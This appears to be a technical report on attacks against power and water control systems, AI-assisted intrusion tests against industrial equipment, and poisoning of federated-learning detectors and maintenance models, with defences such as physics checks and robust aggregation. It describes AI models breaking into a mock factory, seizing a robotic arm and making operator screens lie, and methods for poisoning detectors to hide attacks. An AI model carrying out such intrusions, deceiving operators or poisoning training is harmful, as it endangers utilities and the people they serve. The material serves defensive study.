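The attackers wrecked equipment at about 30 sites and stopped a turbine, so the Polish government (2026) understated the harm when it said in January that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences". The country avoided a blackout partly because the security software at the large plant worked and the staff at the small plant had good backups. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers' choice of target and the size of the grid did more to prevent a blackout than the farms' own security.

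### AI models against test equipment

AI played only a small part in the Polish attack. The function that overwrote files at the manufacturer contained nonsensical comments, so CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote it. The function overwrote only part of each file to save time, but it was slower than overwriting whole files would have been.

Two tests in 2026 show how much more AI can do:

| | Forescout | Booz Allen |
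|---|---|---|
| Target | One controller on a bench | Mock factory with hundreds of devices |
| What the AI received | A working attack on a similar controller, and a copy of the target's firmware | The boundaries of the network |
| Human role | Researcher corrected and guided it | Person approved any physical action |
| Time | 8 h 32 min for the final stage | Just over 16 min to reach the control zone in one run |
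| Result | Attack worked, but a later attempt destroyed the controller | All eight objectives met |

Forescout had earlier written an attack on a controller made by WAGO. Its researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt the attack to a similar controller. They started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which at first found a possible flaw other than the one they wanted. They then switched to the larger Opus 4.6 and told it where to look. The final stage cost $535.74 in usage fees. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI.

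Forescout then asked Claude to extend the attack. Claude tested a program that wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory, which ruined the device permanently. An AI agent that a utility uses to test or repair its own equipment could make the same kind of mistake on a working pump.

Jones (2026) reported the experiment on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. The headline slightly overstates how advanced the AI was. Forescout gives Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models, so its result probably understates what the best models could do at the time.

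The frontier models used by the consultancy Booz Allen needed much less help. According to Pogorelec, the models mapped the network, matched the equipment to known weaknesses and moved into the systems that run production. In the last test, they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. Booz Allen had isolated the laboratory from other networks and required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action.

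The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating, as a skilled engineer could. They saved time by doing in one run what had taken several specialists days.

Restrictions on the models offer some protection. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, a separate set of tests updated in October 2026, found that every US frontier developer it tested restricts autonomous attacks, by making models refuse, screening requests or limiting access to authorised users. But some models that refuse to carry out an attack may still help find flaws, and attackers can choose a model from a developer with fewer restrictions.

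### How far a laboratory resembles a defended plant

Booz Allen's mock factory had real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and the layered network zones of a working plant. Its default passwords were also realistic, since the attackers in the Polish case found them at multiple sites. Forescout's test bench was much less realistic because Claude could contact the controller directly, without going through a firewall.

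Forescout needed an expert and hours of work to break into a WAGO controller through a software flaw, while the attackers in Poland entered a different WAGO controller with its factory-set password. As long as such passwords are common, better AI for finding and exploiting flaws adds less danger than the laboratory results suggest.

Defences slowed the models in Booz Allen's test. Firewalls and security software blocked some attempts or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way. Human attackers in Poland also met obstacles and did not overcome all of them. They never got into the smaller plant's firewall, and they failed to connect to some of its motor drives.

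Staff at a working plant may also notice an intrusion and intervene, though a 16-minute intrusion gives them little time. In Poland, the attackers were in the smaller plant's network for 11 days and nobody noticed. For a plant like that, the lack of monitoring matters more than faster attacks.

Plants also vary more than one mock factory can show. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes many systems that use specialised protocols for niche purposes and need experts who understand them. A model that can move a robotic arm may not be able to damage a chemical process. Booz Allen sells protection for such systems, so it benefits when operators take the threat seriously, but this does not make its measurements wrong.

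One real intrusion partly supports the test results. Pogorelec reports that an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Its publicity calls the case an "AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility", which could suggest that the attacker got further.

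### AI as a tool and AI as a target

These cases differ from the attack Gupta and Yao warn about, in which attackers insert scripts through the APIs of an AI system. The scripts in the US advisory send commands to controllers from outside and don't need an AI system at the plant.

Neither the US agencies nor CERT Polska describes an AI model or its training data as a target. The agencies list process recipes, control strategies and plant configurations among the data at risk. In Poland, the attackers looked for files about industrial control systems and their modernisation. Booz Allen's models targeted controllers, operators' screens and the robotic arm.

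The scripts that the US agencies describe could still corrupt a model indirectly, because they can change the controller memory from which edge computers collect readings. Nobody has reported this happening, and attackers who could stop the pump would gain little from it.

Loss of training data is a more likely side effect. The file-destroying program at the Polish manufacturer targeted databases, spreadsheets, logs and backups, all of which could hold readings used for training. CERT Polska does not say whether the company lost any such data.

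### Running a plant by hand

The OT Cyber Coalition, a US industry group, argues that operators should prepare for attacks that succeed. Its report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that US AI policy should make operational resilience a central goal. Resilience here means keeping essential services running during an attack and restoring them afterwards. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-based defence and resilience.

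Security vendors including Claroty, Forescout and Nozomi Networks founded the coalition in 2022, and they would profit if utilities spent more on monitoring and AI-based defence. The coalition's case for resilience is more credible, because software vendors earn little when a water company trains its staff to open valves by hand.

The Polish attack supports that case. At the smaller heat plant, staff could reset the controllers and reload their programs, but the substations at the wind and solar farms normally have no staff. If the grid operator had needed to change the farms' output that day, it would probably have had to send people through the snow to about 30 sites.

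To run a plant by hand, on-site staff need practice, controls that work without the network, and readings that an attacker cannot falsify. In Booz Allen's test, a model took over the operators' displays and identified that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Staff facing such an attack would need a gauge on the pump itself. If an AI model adjusts the plant's settings, staff also need a record of safe values to use when they switch the model off.

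Protection relays detect electrical faults and cut the power within a fraction of a second. People can't do this manually in time, so the relays have to keep working by themselves, and fail-safe design matters more for them than staff training. In two cases in Poland, the attackers disabled protection relays through a default account. According to CERT Polska, that account would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

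## Corrupted training: experiments with false data and false updates

No public report describes an attacker corrupting an AI model at a power or water operator. The evidence that it could happen comes from experiments, most of them on recorded data. Researchers have corrupted models by three routes, which require different kinds of access:

- **False readings:** An attacker feeds false sensor readings into the data that a model will later train on. Control of one sensor can be enough, because the plant's own systems store the reading and pass it on.
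- **Wrong labels:** An attacker changes the labels on accurate readings, for example by marking a worn bearing as normal.
- **False updates:** In federated learning, an attacker who controls a site's training computer changes the update before it goes to the server. This needs no false data at all.

According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), wrong labels are generally easier to detect than false data with correct labels, because a wrong label visibly does not match the reading.

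### How far one site can pull the average

In federated averaging, the server weights each site's model by its share of the total samples, N_j / N. If site j returns a false value m_j′ for a model weight instead of the honest value m_j, the shared value changes by

change = (N_j / N) × (m_j′ − m_j)

Suppose a utility has twelve pumping stations with 10,000 samples each. False readings at one station move one weight in its local model from 0.50 to 0.80. That weight in the shared model rises by a twelfth of the change, from 0.50 to 0.525. The error can build up over many rounds, but updates from the other eleven stations pull the weight back each time.

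The station's share limits the damage only if the change in the station's own value is also limited. Training on false data limits that change to some extent, but an attacker who edits the update directly faces no such limit.

The limit also fails if the server accepts a false sample count. If the same station reports 110,000 samples, its share rises to half. The server normally can't count the samples, because they never leave the site. A utility can check whether a reported count is plausible, since it knows what equipment each station has. A sensor that stores one reading a minute produces 43,200 readings in 30 days, so the server should reject a count of 110,000 for that period.

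A simpler defence is to cap each participant's data. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found this highly effective against false data. A cap of 20,000 samples would hold the station's share to about 15%, however many samples it claimed to have. The cap also limits the size of the station's update, which in their tests grew with the amount of mislabelled data.

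Attackers who hold a small share of all the training data can still hold a large share of one class. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), attackers relabelled one class of images in a federated image classifier. Relabelling had little effect when the attackers held 21.4% of that class. When three attacking clients held 64.3% of it, the model gave their chosen label to 12.6% of the test images in the class. The averaged model roughly fits everyone's data pooled together, so it favours the false label only when that label outnumbers the true one.

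Serious faults are rare, so one station may hold most of a utility's examples of them. If 150 of the utility's 200 recorded worn bearings come from one station, that station supplies 75% of the model's training examples of worn bearings but only 8.3% of the total data.

### False readings at a water treatment plant

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies detectors that learn a plant's normal physical behaviour and flag departures from it. Plants retrain such detectors because equipment and processes change over time. Using records from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant built for research in Singapore, the researchers simulated an attacker who controls one water-level sensor and wants a later attack, such as overflowing a tank, to go unnoticed.

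Their results depended heavily on how many readings the detector examined at once. With two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks they tried, using between 1 and 11 stretches of false data. With 30 readings at a time, it hid six and needed between 5 and 39 stretches.

Longer sequences were therefore one defence, and they reduced the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the alarm threshold also made many of the attacks fail, and Kravchik and colleagues could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. On artificial signals, they ran a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side. Hiding the larger of two attacks took 8 stretches of false data against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone and 62 against both together.

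The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, so the results are a worst case. The attack often needed more false data than the detector's original training set contained, and the computation was too slow to run live. Kravchik and colleagues concluded that the detectors have some inherent robustness.

Later work asked what happens when several sites train a detector together. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, divided SWaT's normal records into ten equal "sites" and made three of them hostile. The hostile sites mixed recordings of attacks into their training data as if they were normal operation, so that the shared detector would learn to ignore them. These are the averages over 20 runs with plain averaging:

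| Training | F1 score | Recall on targeted attacks | Recall on other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest sites only | 0.771 | 19.8% | 71.5% |
| Three hostile sites added | 0.773 | 13.3% | 71.1% |
| Hostile sites, with a physics check | 0.770 | 18.6% | 71.1% |

The attack on training cut recall by a third for the attacks it targeted. The overall F1 score did not change because those attacks are a small part of the test data. An operator who watched only that score would not notice the drop in recall.

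The paper's headline figure is larger, at 11.7 points, but it averages only the 11 runs in which the loss was at least one point. The average loss over all 20 runs is 6.5 points. Even without the corrupted training, the detector caught only about a fifth of these attack readings. On records from a water distribution network, the loss was only 0.6 points, but the detector there was already so weak, with an F1 score of about 0.26, that its score had little room to fall.

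### Checking the data against the physics

The physics check in the last row of the table tests whether a site's readings could all be true at once. In a tank with cross-section A, the water level L obeys

A × dL/dt = inflow − outflow

Suppose a tank with a cross-section of 2 square metres takes in 2.5 cubic metres an hour and lets nothing out. Its level should rise by about 1.7 millimetres in five seconds. In one recorded attack on SWaT, the false level reading fell by 5 millimetres every five seconds while the tank was filling, which contradicts the flow meter readings. Other rules check that the flow in a pipe is consistent with whether its pump is on. Software derives the rules from records of normal operation. The server leaves a site out of the round if more than 1% of its rows break a rule.

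The check accepted the data of all 25 honest sites across three water datasets. An attacker who knows the rules can adjust false data to satisfy them, and 38 of 60 adjusted batches passed. However, the adjustment alone removed about half of the damage. Together, the adjustment and the check's exclusions removed 82% of the damage under plain averaging.

That 82% probably overstates how well the method works. Nijsse and colleagues started with five rules, which covered 12 of SWaT's 35 recorded attacks and missed one that lasted ten hours. They then loosened the settings to get nine rules covering 20 attacks, and the 82% comes from this larger set. With five rules, excluding sites added no significant protection beyond the effect of the adjustment. The check also depends on the plant measuring the relevant physics. On records from a boiler and turbine test bed, the software found no useful rules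 and admitted everything, so a heat and power plant would gain nothing from it yet.

The sites don't have to reveal their readings. Each one sends a short cryptographic proof about a random sample of 32 rows out of 1,024, and the proof takes 12 seconds to compute. Honest batches fail this test about 1.5% of the time, so with ten sites and 25 rounds, the server would wrongly leave out about four of 250 contributions.

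A more serious gap is that nothing ensures that the update comes from training on the checked data. A hostile site can get past the check by submitting genuine data and training on something else, or by training honestly and then altering the update.

### Wrong labels and false updates among many devices

An attacker may not need to control a participating site. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, tested a system in which each home's network gateway trains a detector on traffic from its smart devices. Hacked devices mixed malicious traffic into their normal traffic, and the uncompromised gateways trained on the mixture. In a test with 100 gateways, hacked devices behind 20 were enough to make the shared model accept all the malicious traffic. With hacked devices behind 5 or fewer gateways, the attack did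 not fully succeed.

Securing the edge computers is therefore not enough for a utility, because a hacked sensor can corrupt training even when the edge computer it sends data to has not been compromised.

Singh and two co-authors have since measured how the damage grows with the share of hostile devices. Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, trained an intrusion detector on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial network traffic. They simulated 100 devices with between 500 and 5,000 samples each, and gave each device only three of the traffic classes. Accuracy fell as follows:

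| Hostile devices | Plain averaging, wrong labels | Plain averaging, false updates | With defence, wrong labels | With defence, false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 71.3% | 93.2% | 91.7% |

The defence measures which traffic features drive each updated model's predictions and drops updates that differ sharply from the rest. It also starts from a higher accuracy than plain averaging, so it is fairer to compare how much accuracy each loses. With 30% of devices spreading wrong labels, accuracy fell by 4.6 points with the defence and 26.4 points with plain averaging.

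Under plain averaging, wrong labels did more harm than false updates at the two higher shares, but false updates did slightly more harm to the defended system at every share. The result for plain averaging is surprising because Wingarz and colleagues judged targeted model poisoning the more damaging of the two. The false updates in this test were fairly simple distortions, and a more careful attacker could probably do more harm with the same access.

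The defence relies on clean validation data at the servers that combine the updates. FLTrust, the aggregation rule that did best against false data in the SWaT experiment, with a loss of 1.4 to 2.0 points, also relies on clean data at the server. A utility that runs all its own stations can supply such data. Competing companies that train together because they want to keep their records private may find it harder to agree on whose data to trust.

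One small experiment found much less harm. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) trained an intrusion detector across three sites and flipped 60% of the labels at one of them. That site's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined model stayed stable. They suggest that a server could identify a hostile site by this drop in accuracy. But a hostile site could report a false accuracy, so the server would have to measure it independently. Their system also pools decision trees from each site instead of averaging weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about federated averaging.

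### Are these attackers realistic?

Most of these experiments assume the attacker controls a large part of the system. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), another study of intrusion detection for connected devices, tests attack rates of up to 50%. Overall accuracy was 0.761 without its defence and 0.991 with it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that such assumptions greatly exaggerate the danger. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for attackers who feed in false data, and 0.01% for attackers who alter updates, because altering updates requires breaking into each device.

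They found much smaller losses at those shares, even with plain averaging. On CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with false updates. Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, kept losses to about one percentage point or less. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) also cites work showing that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it has little effect.

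Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, was an exception in their results. Under plain averaging, false updates from only 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%, though the simple defences were effective against them.

The losses are low mainly because these systems use a small random sample of participants in each round. If a million phones take part, 100 of them are hostile, and the server picks 50 at random for each round, a hostile phone appears in only about one round in 200.

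In a utility with twelve stations, every station takes part in every round, so even one hostile station is 8.3% of the total. That is 83 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data. It also lies between the two shares that Nguyen and colleagues reported, and is close to the 10% at which Singh and colleagues measured a loss of about five points. None of these experiments tested one hostile site in twelve.

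The difference matters more for false updates. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model trained with plain averaging stops learning as soon as the server selects a single client that sends false updates. With phones, the server selects such a client occasionally, but with one hostile station among twelve it does so in every round. Limiting the size of updates would help, since one station could then move the average by at most a twelfth of the limit per round. Still, the researchers found that false data became effective against this defence when about 10% of clients were hostile, uncomfortably close to one station in twelve (8.3%).

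They argue separately that false updates are impractical in groups of up to a hundred organisations, such as banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside for a long time to keep sending false updates. In their simulations, false data had no effect on these groups, even when a few members held all of it.

How well this fits a utility depends on how well the utility maintains its stations. The Polish attack is evidence against assuming good maintenance, because the attackers got into at least 30 wind and solar farms, many with factory-set passwords. Stations of one utility often share contractors, equipment and passwords, so an intruder who reaches one may reach several. Intruders also stay long enough to interfere with training. Nijsse and colleagues cite the security company Dragos, which found that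 ransomware groups spend an average of 42 days inside industrial networks.

The simulations of organisations also covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack would suit a saboteur better, because a saboteur wants the detector to miss one thing and otherwise work normally. In the SWaT experiment, such an attack worked with three in ten sites hostile.

An attacker who can already stop a pump has little reason to corrupt a maintenance model. Corrupting an intrusion detector makes more sense because it helps hide a later attack. A utility with limited money should therefore fix its passwords first, then protect the training of its detectors, and then that of its maintenance models.

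### Noticing lost data, altered data and altered weights

Gupta and Yao's warning mentions both lost data and badly trained models. An operator would notice them in different ways:

| Problem | How an operator could notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Missing files, failed jobs, falling record counts | Restore a backup |
| Altered data | Comparison with an offline copy, physics checks, tests on known faults | Remove the false data and retrain |
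| Altered weights | A file that no longer matches its signature or the approved copy | Reinstall the approved model |

**Lost data** is usually the easiest to notice, particularly when ransomware has encrypted it. Ransomware on a user's computer can also reach cloud storage, and Pakmehr and colleagues point out that the cloud provider usually can't help unless its service keeps regular backups. Selective deletion is harder to notice. If somebody removes the 150 worn-bearing records from one station, the utility's total of 120,000 samples falls by only about 0.1%. Counting the records for each fault at each site would reveal the gap.

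Altered data is harder to notice because every file is present and every value looks plausible. If the data changed after storage, comparing it with an offline copy will reveal the change. But if the sensor reported false readings from the start, the offline copy contains them too, and the operator needs other evidence, such as flow meter readings that don't match the reported tank level.

Testing the finished model on known faults can also reveal the damage, but only with enough examples. If a model normally recognises 18 of 20 recorded worn bearings and now recognises 16, chance could easily explain the difference. Untargeted damage can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator without a reliable benchmark may mistake the reduced accuracy for the best the model can do.

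In federated learning, the server cannot easily tell an unusual site from a hostile one, as Sen and Dasgupta explain in *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026). Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result. This protects each site's privacy but prevents the server from checking individual updates.

Altered weights on an edge computer are easy to detect if the operator has a trusted copy to compare them with. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges*, recommend that devices accept only authenticated updates and use remote attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically that it is running approved software. But they warn that an approved model may itself be malicious. A model trained on false data comes out of the normal training process with a valid signature, so it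 passes all these checks.

Recovery can also fail. Singh and colleagues' system returns to the previous model if accuracy falls to 80% or less of its earlier level, which is about 75.4% for a model that starts at 94.2%. With plain averaging and 20% of devices spreading wrong labels, accuracy ended at 78.4%, so the rule would not have triggered even if the whole fall had happened in one round. It also would not have detected the poisoning of the SWaT detector, whose overall score did not fall. A rule based on each type of fault or attack would be more sensitive, if the operator has enough examples of each.

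Going back one round helps only if the previous model was clean. After a slow attack, the operator has to find the last model trained before the false data arrived, which requires an archive of old models and a record of the data and sites used to train each one. Singh and colleagues quarantine a suspect device until it passes five attestation checks in a row. Those checks cover the device's software, so a device with a hacked sensor but intact software could rejoin and keep sending false readings.

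Many secure update systems also block older versions, so that attackers can't bring back one with a known flaw. Oesch and colleagues list this among the standard protections. It can also stop the operator from restoring the last clean model, because that model is an older version. The operator would have to sign the old weights again under a new version number, and should test this procedure before an emergency.

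## Why a mixed fleet of devices is hard to defend

An operator that has to restore a clean model or fix a flaw must do it on every kind of device it owns. Gupta and Yao wrote that devices differ so much that robust defences are hard to design, and their claim covers two problems. The first is that engineers cannot protect very different devices in the same way. Better chips would ease this engineering problem but not the second, which is statistical. When sites train a model together, the server cannot easily tell an honest site with unusual equipment from a hostile one.

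### What a signature costs on a small chip

Oesch and colleagues argue that no single mechanism secures an edge AI device. Some processors have a protected area that hides a model from other software, but it doesn't stop someone with physical access to the device, and it usually has room for only part of a model. According to Sen and Dasgupta, many of the smallest chips lack a full version of this area. Engineers also can't run the same code on every device, as Yang and colleagues pointed out, so each defence needs several versions.

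Researchers have measured how well small devices run cryptography, which makes their limits easier to judge. The recent figures are for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. These matter for infrastructure because equipment bought today may still be running when such computers can forge the signatures now in common use. ML-DSA is NIST's main standard for these signatures, and SLH-DSA is a slower, more cautious alternative. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives times for the Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller (a small computer on one chip). *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) covers the simpler Cortex-M0+.

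| Chip | Scheme | Time for one signature |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop or server processor | ML-DSA-44 | 0.06 ms |
| Cortex-M4 | ML-DSA-44 | 23 to 72 ms, depending on memory |
| Cortex-M0+ | ML-DSA-44 | 159 ms |
| Cortex-M0+ | ML-DSA-87, the strongest version | 355 ms |
| Cortex-M4 | SLH-DSA-128f, the faster version | 2.2 s |
| Cortex-M4 | SLH-DSA-128s, with shorter signatures | 46 s |

The Cortex-M0+ takes about 2,600 times as long to sign as the desktop processor. That is fine for a pump sensor that reports once a minute, since signing would take up 0.3% of its time. It is far too slow for substation messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds. Even the best Cortex-M4 time is almost eight times that limit.

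ML-DSA signing times vary because the algorithm discards any attempt that might leak information about the key and starts again. In a run of 10,000 signatures on the Cortex-M0+, the average was 183 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took 584 milliseconds or more. Checking a signature took a steady 44 milliseconds, so even a very small chip can verify a signed model or firmware file, although it also needs time to hash the file.

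Attestation normally ends with a signature over the device's report, so the signing times are a minimum for attestation too.

*Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* identifies energy and the volume of data sent as the real constraints. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, while a vibration reading may be two bytes. A sensor that signed one reading a minute would send about 3.5 megabytes of signatures a day. Signing one summary of each hour's readings would reduce this to 58 kilobytes, but the receiver could not verify a reading until the hour was over, so alarms would need their own signatures.

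There is less evidence on energy use. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) found that ML-DSA-44 used 19 to 24% more energy than ECDSA, an older signature scheme, on 32-bit Raspberry Pi computers, but only 1.3% more on a Raspberry Pi 4. These computers are more like gateways than battery-powered sensors.

### Keys and updates over twenty years

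Maintenance is the harder part of the engineering problem. Suppose a utility has 600 devices from six vendors, each device with its own key, and renews every key every two years. Over twenty years, staff must make 6,000 renewals, and each vendor may have a different tool. If staff miss one, the device either loses its network connection or keeps working because someone has turned off the check for expired keys.

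A mixed fleet is also hard to update. Chigullapally and colleagues note that many industrial devices have limited means of updating, and that installing a patch often means stopping production, so operators delay it or skip it. Siemens released its January fix under six version numbers for its own products and released no fix for 19 old lines of its device kit. Wingarz and colleagues conclude that edge devices need safeguards that are cheap and work at scale, but installing even a cheap safeguard costs money if a technician has to drive to each site.

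### Moving the work to gateways and security chips

The usual reply is that a gateway can protect small devices. Sen and Dasgupta describe tiered designs in which sensors use only light protections and a more capable gateway handles the demanding security work. The gateway can sign readings, store logs and detect unusual traffic. An old controller that will never support signatures can connect through the gateway by cable.

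A security chip stores a device's key and signs with it internally, so an intruder who copies the device's files doesn't get the key. In August 2025, NIST published a lightweight cryptography standard, based on the Ascon family of algorithms, that can encrypt and authenticate short messages between sensor and gateway using little memory. Both ends share a secret key, so this takes much less computation than signing, but someone still has to put a different key in each sensor and keep track of them all.

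This reply answers most of the worry about weak processors, but it also moves the risk. A gateway signs whatever data its sensors send, and in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, hacked devices corrupted a shared detector through gateways that had not been hacked. A gateway is also a more valuable target than any one sensor, as the remote-access devices at the Polish wind and solar farms were.

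Security hardware varies too. Oesch and colleagues cite an attack called Starbleed, which broke the protection of the stored design on two families of Xilinx programmable chips. The flaw doesn't necessarily extend to other families, so engineers have to assess each platform separately. They also have to check that attestation covers the whole device, because a report on the main processor doesn't verify an attached AI accelerator.

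### Five updates and one server

Robust aggregation gives unusual updates less weight or none, so it can discount legitimate updates from a station with unusual equipment or water. More hardware does not solve this statistical problem.

Suppose five pumping stations train a shared model, and their updates to one weight are 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 2.0 and 5.0. Perhaps the last station pumps sandy water, which wears its bearings in a way that the others never see. Or perhaps somebody has hacked it. The server wants the average of the honest stations:

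| | If 5.0 is honest | If 5.0 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest stations | 1.84 | 1.05 |
| Error of the plain average, 1.84 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Error of the median, 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Error of the midpoint, 1.445 | 0.395 | 0.395 |

The server receives the same five numbers whether the station is honest or hostile, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both cases. The plain average is exact if the station is honest and poor if it is hostile, and the median is nearly the reverse. The midpoint between 1.84 and 1.05 limits the worst-case error to 0.395, the lowest limit any fixed rule can guarantee from these numbers alone.

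Common robust rules for combining model updates from many sites can fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a model to read handwritten digits across 20 sites that held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Taking the median of each weight separately reached only 80.4%, because the model learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. A model trained this way across a utility's devices could ignore rare faults for the same reason.

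Researchers have devised an attack that exploits the differences between sites, in which the hostile sites all copy one honest site's update. The server can't filter out the copies, because each one matches a genuine update, but together they give that site too much influence.

### The error that no rule removes

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any training algorithm, there is a set of sites for which

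E‖∇f(x̂)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

- x̂ is the model that the algorithm produces.
- f is the average loss (a measure of the model's mistakes) over the honest sites.
- ∇f is the gradient of that loss, which is zero at the best model. The left side therefore measures how far training ends from its goal.
- E is the average over any randomness in the algorithm.
- δ is the largest share of sites that may be hostile.
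- ζ² limits how different the honest sites are. It caps the average squared distance between one honest site's gradient and the honest average.
- Ω means "at least a fixed constant times".

The unavoidable error grows in proportion to the attackers' share, δ, and to the dissimilarity of the honest sites, ζ². The loss also stays above its minimum by at least a constant times δζ²/μ, where μ is the least curvature of the loss. Training for longer doesn't help, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

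The five stations can serve as a check. If each station has the loss ½(x − u)², where u is its update, the best shared value is the mean of the updates and μ is 1. One station in five may be hostile, so δ is 0.2. If all five are honest, the average squared distance of their updates from the mean is 2.83, so δζ² is 0.57. The best guaranteed squared error is 0.395², or 0.156, a little over a quarter of δζ².

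A simpler case shows where the product comes from. Let most sites agree exactly, and let a share δ of them differ from the rest by a distance a. Whether the odd sites are honest changes the correct average by δa, so any rule is wrong by at least δa/2 in one of the two cases. If they are honest, ζ² equals δ(1 − δ)a². Substituting for a gives a squared error of at least

δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

which is never less than a quarter of δζ².

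The theorem describes the worst case, so the error in a given fleet may be smaller. Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the error disappears if there are few enough attackers and the model is large enough to fit every site's data at once. The honest sites' gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point, so false updates stand out late in training. They consider models this large realistic for modern deep learning. This is less certain at the edge, where engineers choose compact models to save memory.

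Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, made the limit more exact. They describe a robust rule by a number κ, which limits how far the rule's result can be from the honest sites' average, relative to the spread among those sites. With b hostile sites among n, κ cannot be smaller than b/(n − 2b). For twelve stations, that minimum rises much faster than the number of hostile stations, from 0.1 with one to 0.5 with three and 2.5 with five.

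Ruan and colleagues showed that the error floor for such rules is proportional to κG²/(1 − κB²), where G² plays the same role as ζ² and B accounts for differences between sites that grow with the gradient. If κB² reaches 1, the guarantee no longer holds. Averaging each site's recent gradients removes the error from random sampling but not the error from real differences between sites. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proposes a new rule whose error also matches the floor up to a constant, so further improvements of this kind can only reduce the constant.

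### Shuffling and mixing the updates

Much of the loss in practice comes from aggregation rules whose error exceeds the theoretical minimum. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, reduces some of this loss. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the averages of honest updates have about half the variance of the individual updates.

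When updates are averaged in groups, one false update corrupts its whole group's average. If one of twelve stations is hostile, averaging in pairs makes one of the six averages bad, so the hostile share doubles from 8.3% to 16.7%. The method works only if the robust rule can tolerate that larger share.

In the results below, Krum is a rule that picks the single update closest to its neighbours, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Clipping pulls in any update that lies too far from a starting guess. In the copying attack, 5 of 25 sites were hostile. The figures are accuracy on handwritten digits, in per cent, with different data at each site:

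| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, groups of two | Copying attack | Copying attack, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing improved every rule that did poorly without it. Clipping worked almost as well without bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend clipping for practical use. But clipping requires a distance limit that depends on how much the sites differ, which an operator may not know in advance. The plain average does well here only because the copied updates are honest.

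Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) criticise bucketing in *Fixing by Mixing* because its random shuffle weakens its worst-case protection. They instead replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, where n is the number of sites and f is the number that may be hostile. They then apply a robust rule. The method needs an honest majority and an estimate of f.

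With the five stations and f = 1, mixing changes each of the four lower updates to 1.05 and changes 5.0 to 2.25. The median is then 1.05, which is correct if the station that sent 5.0 is hostile. If that station is honest, the error is 0.79, slightly worse than the ordinary median's 0.74. Mixing can bring the error within a constant factor of the floor, but it can't reveal whether the station is hostile.

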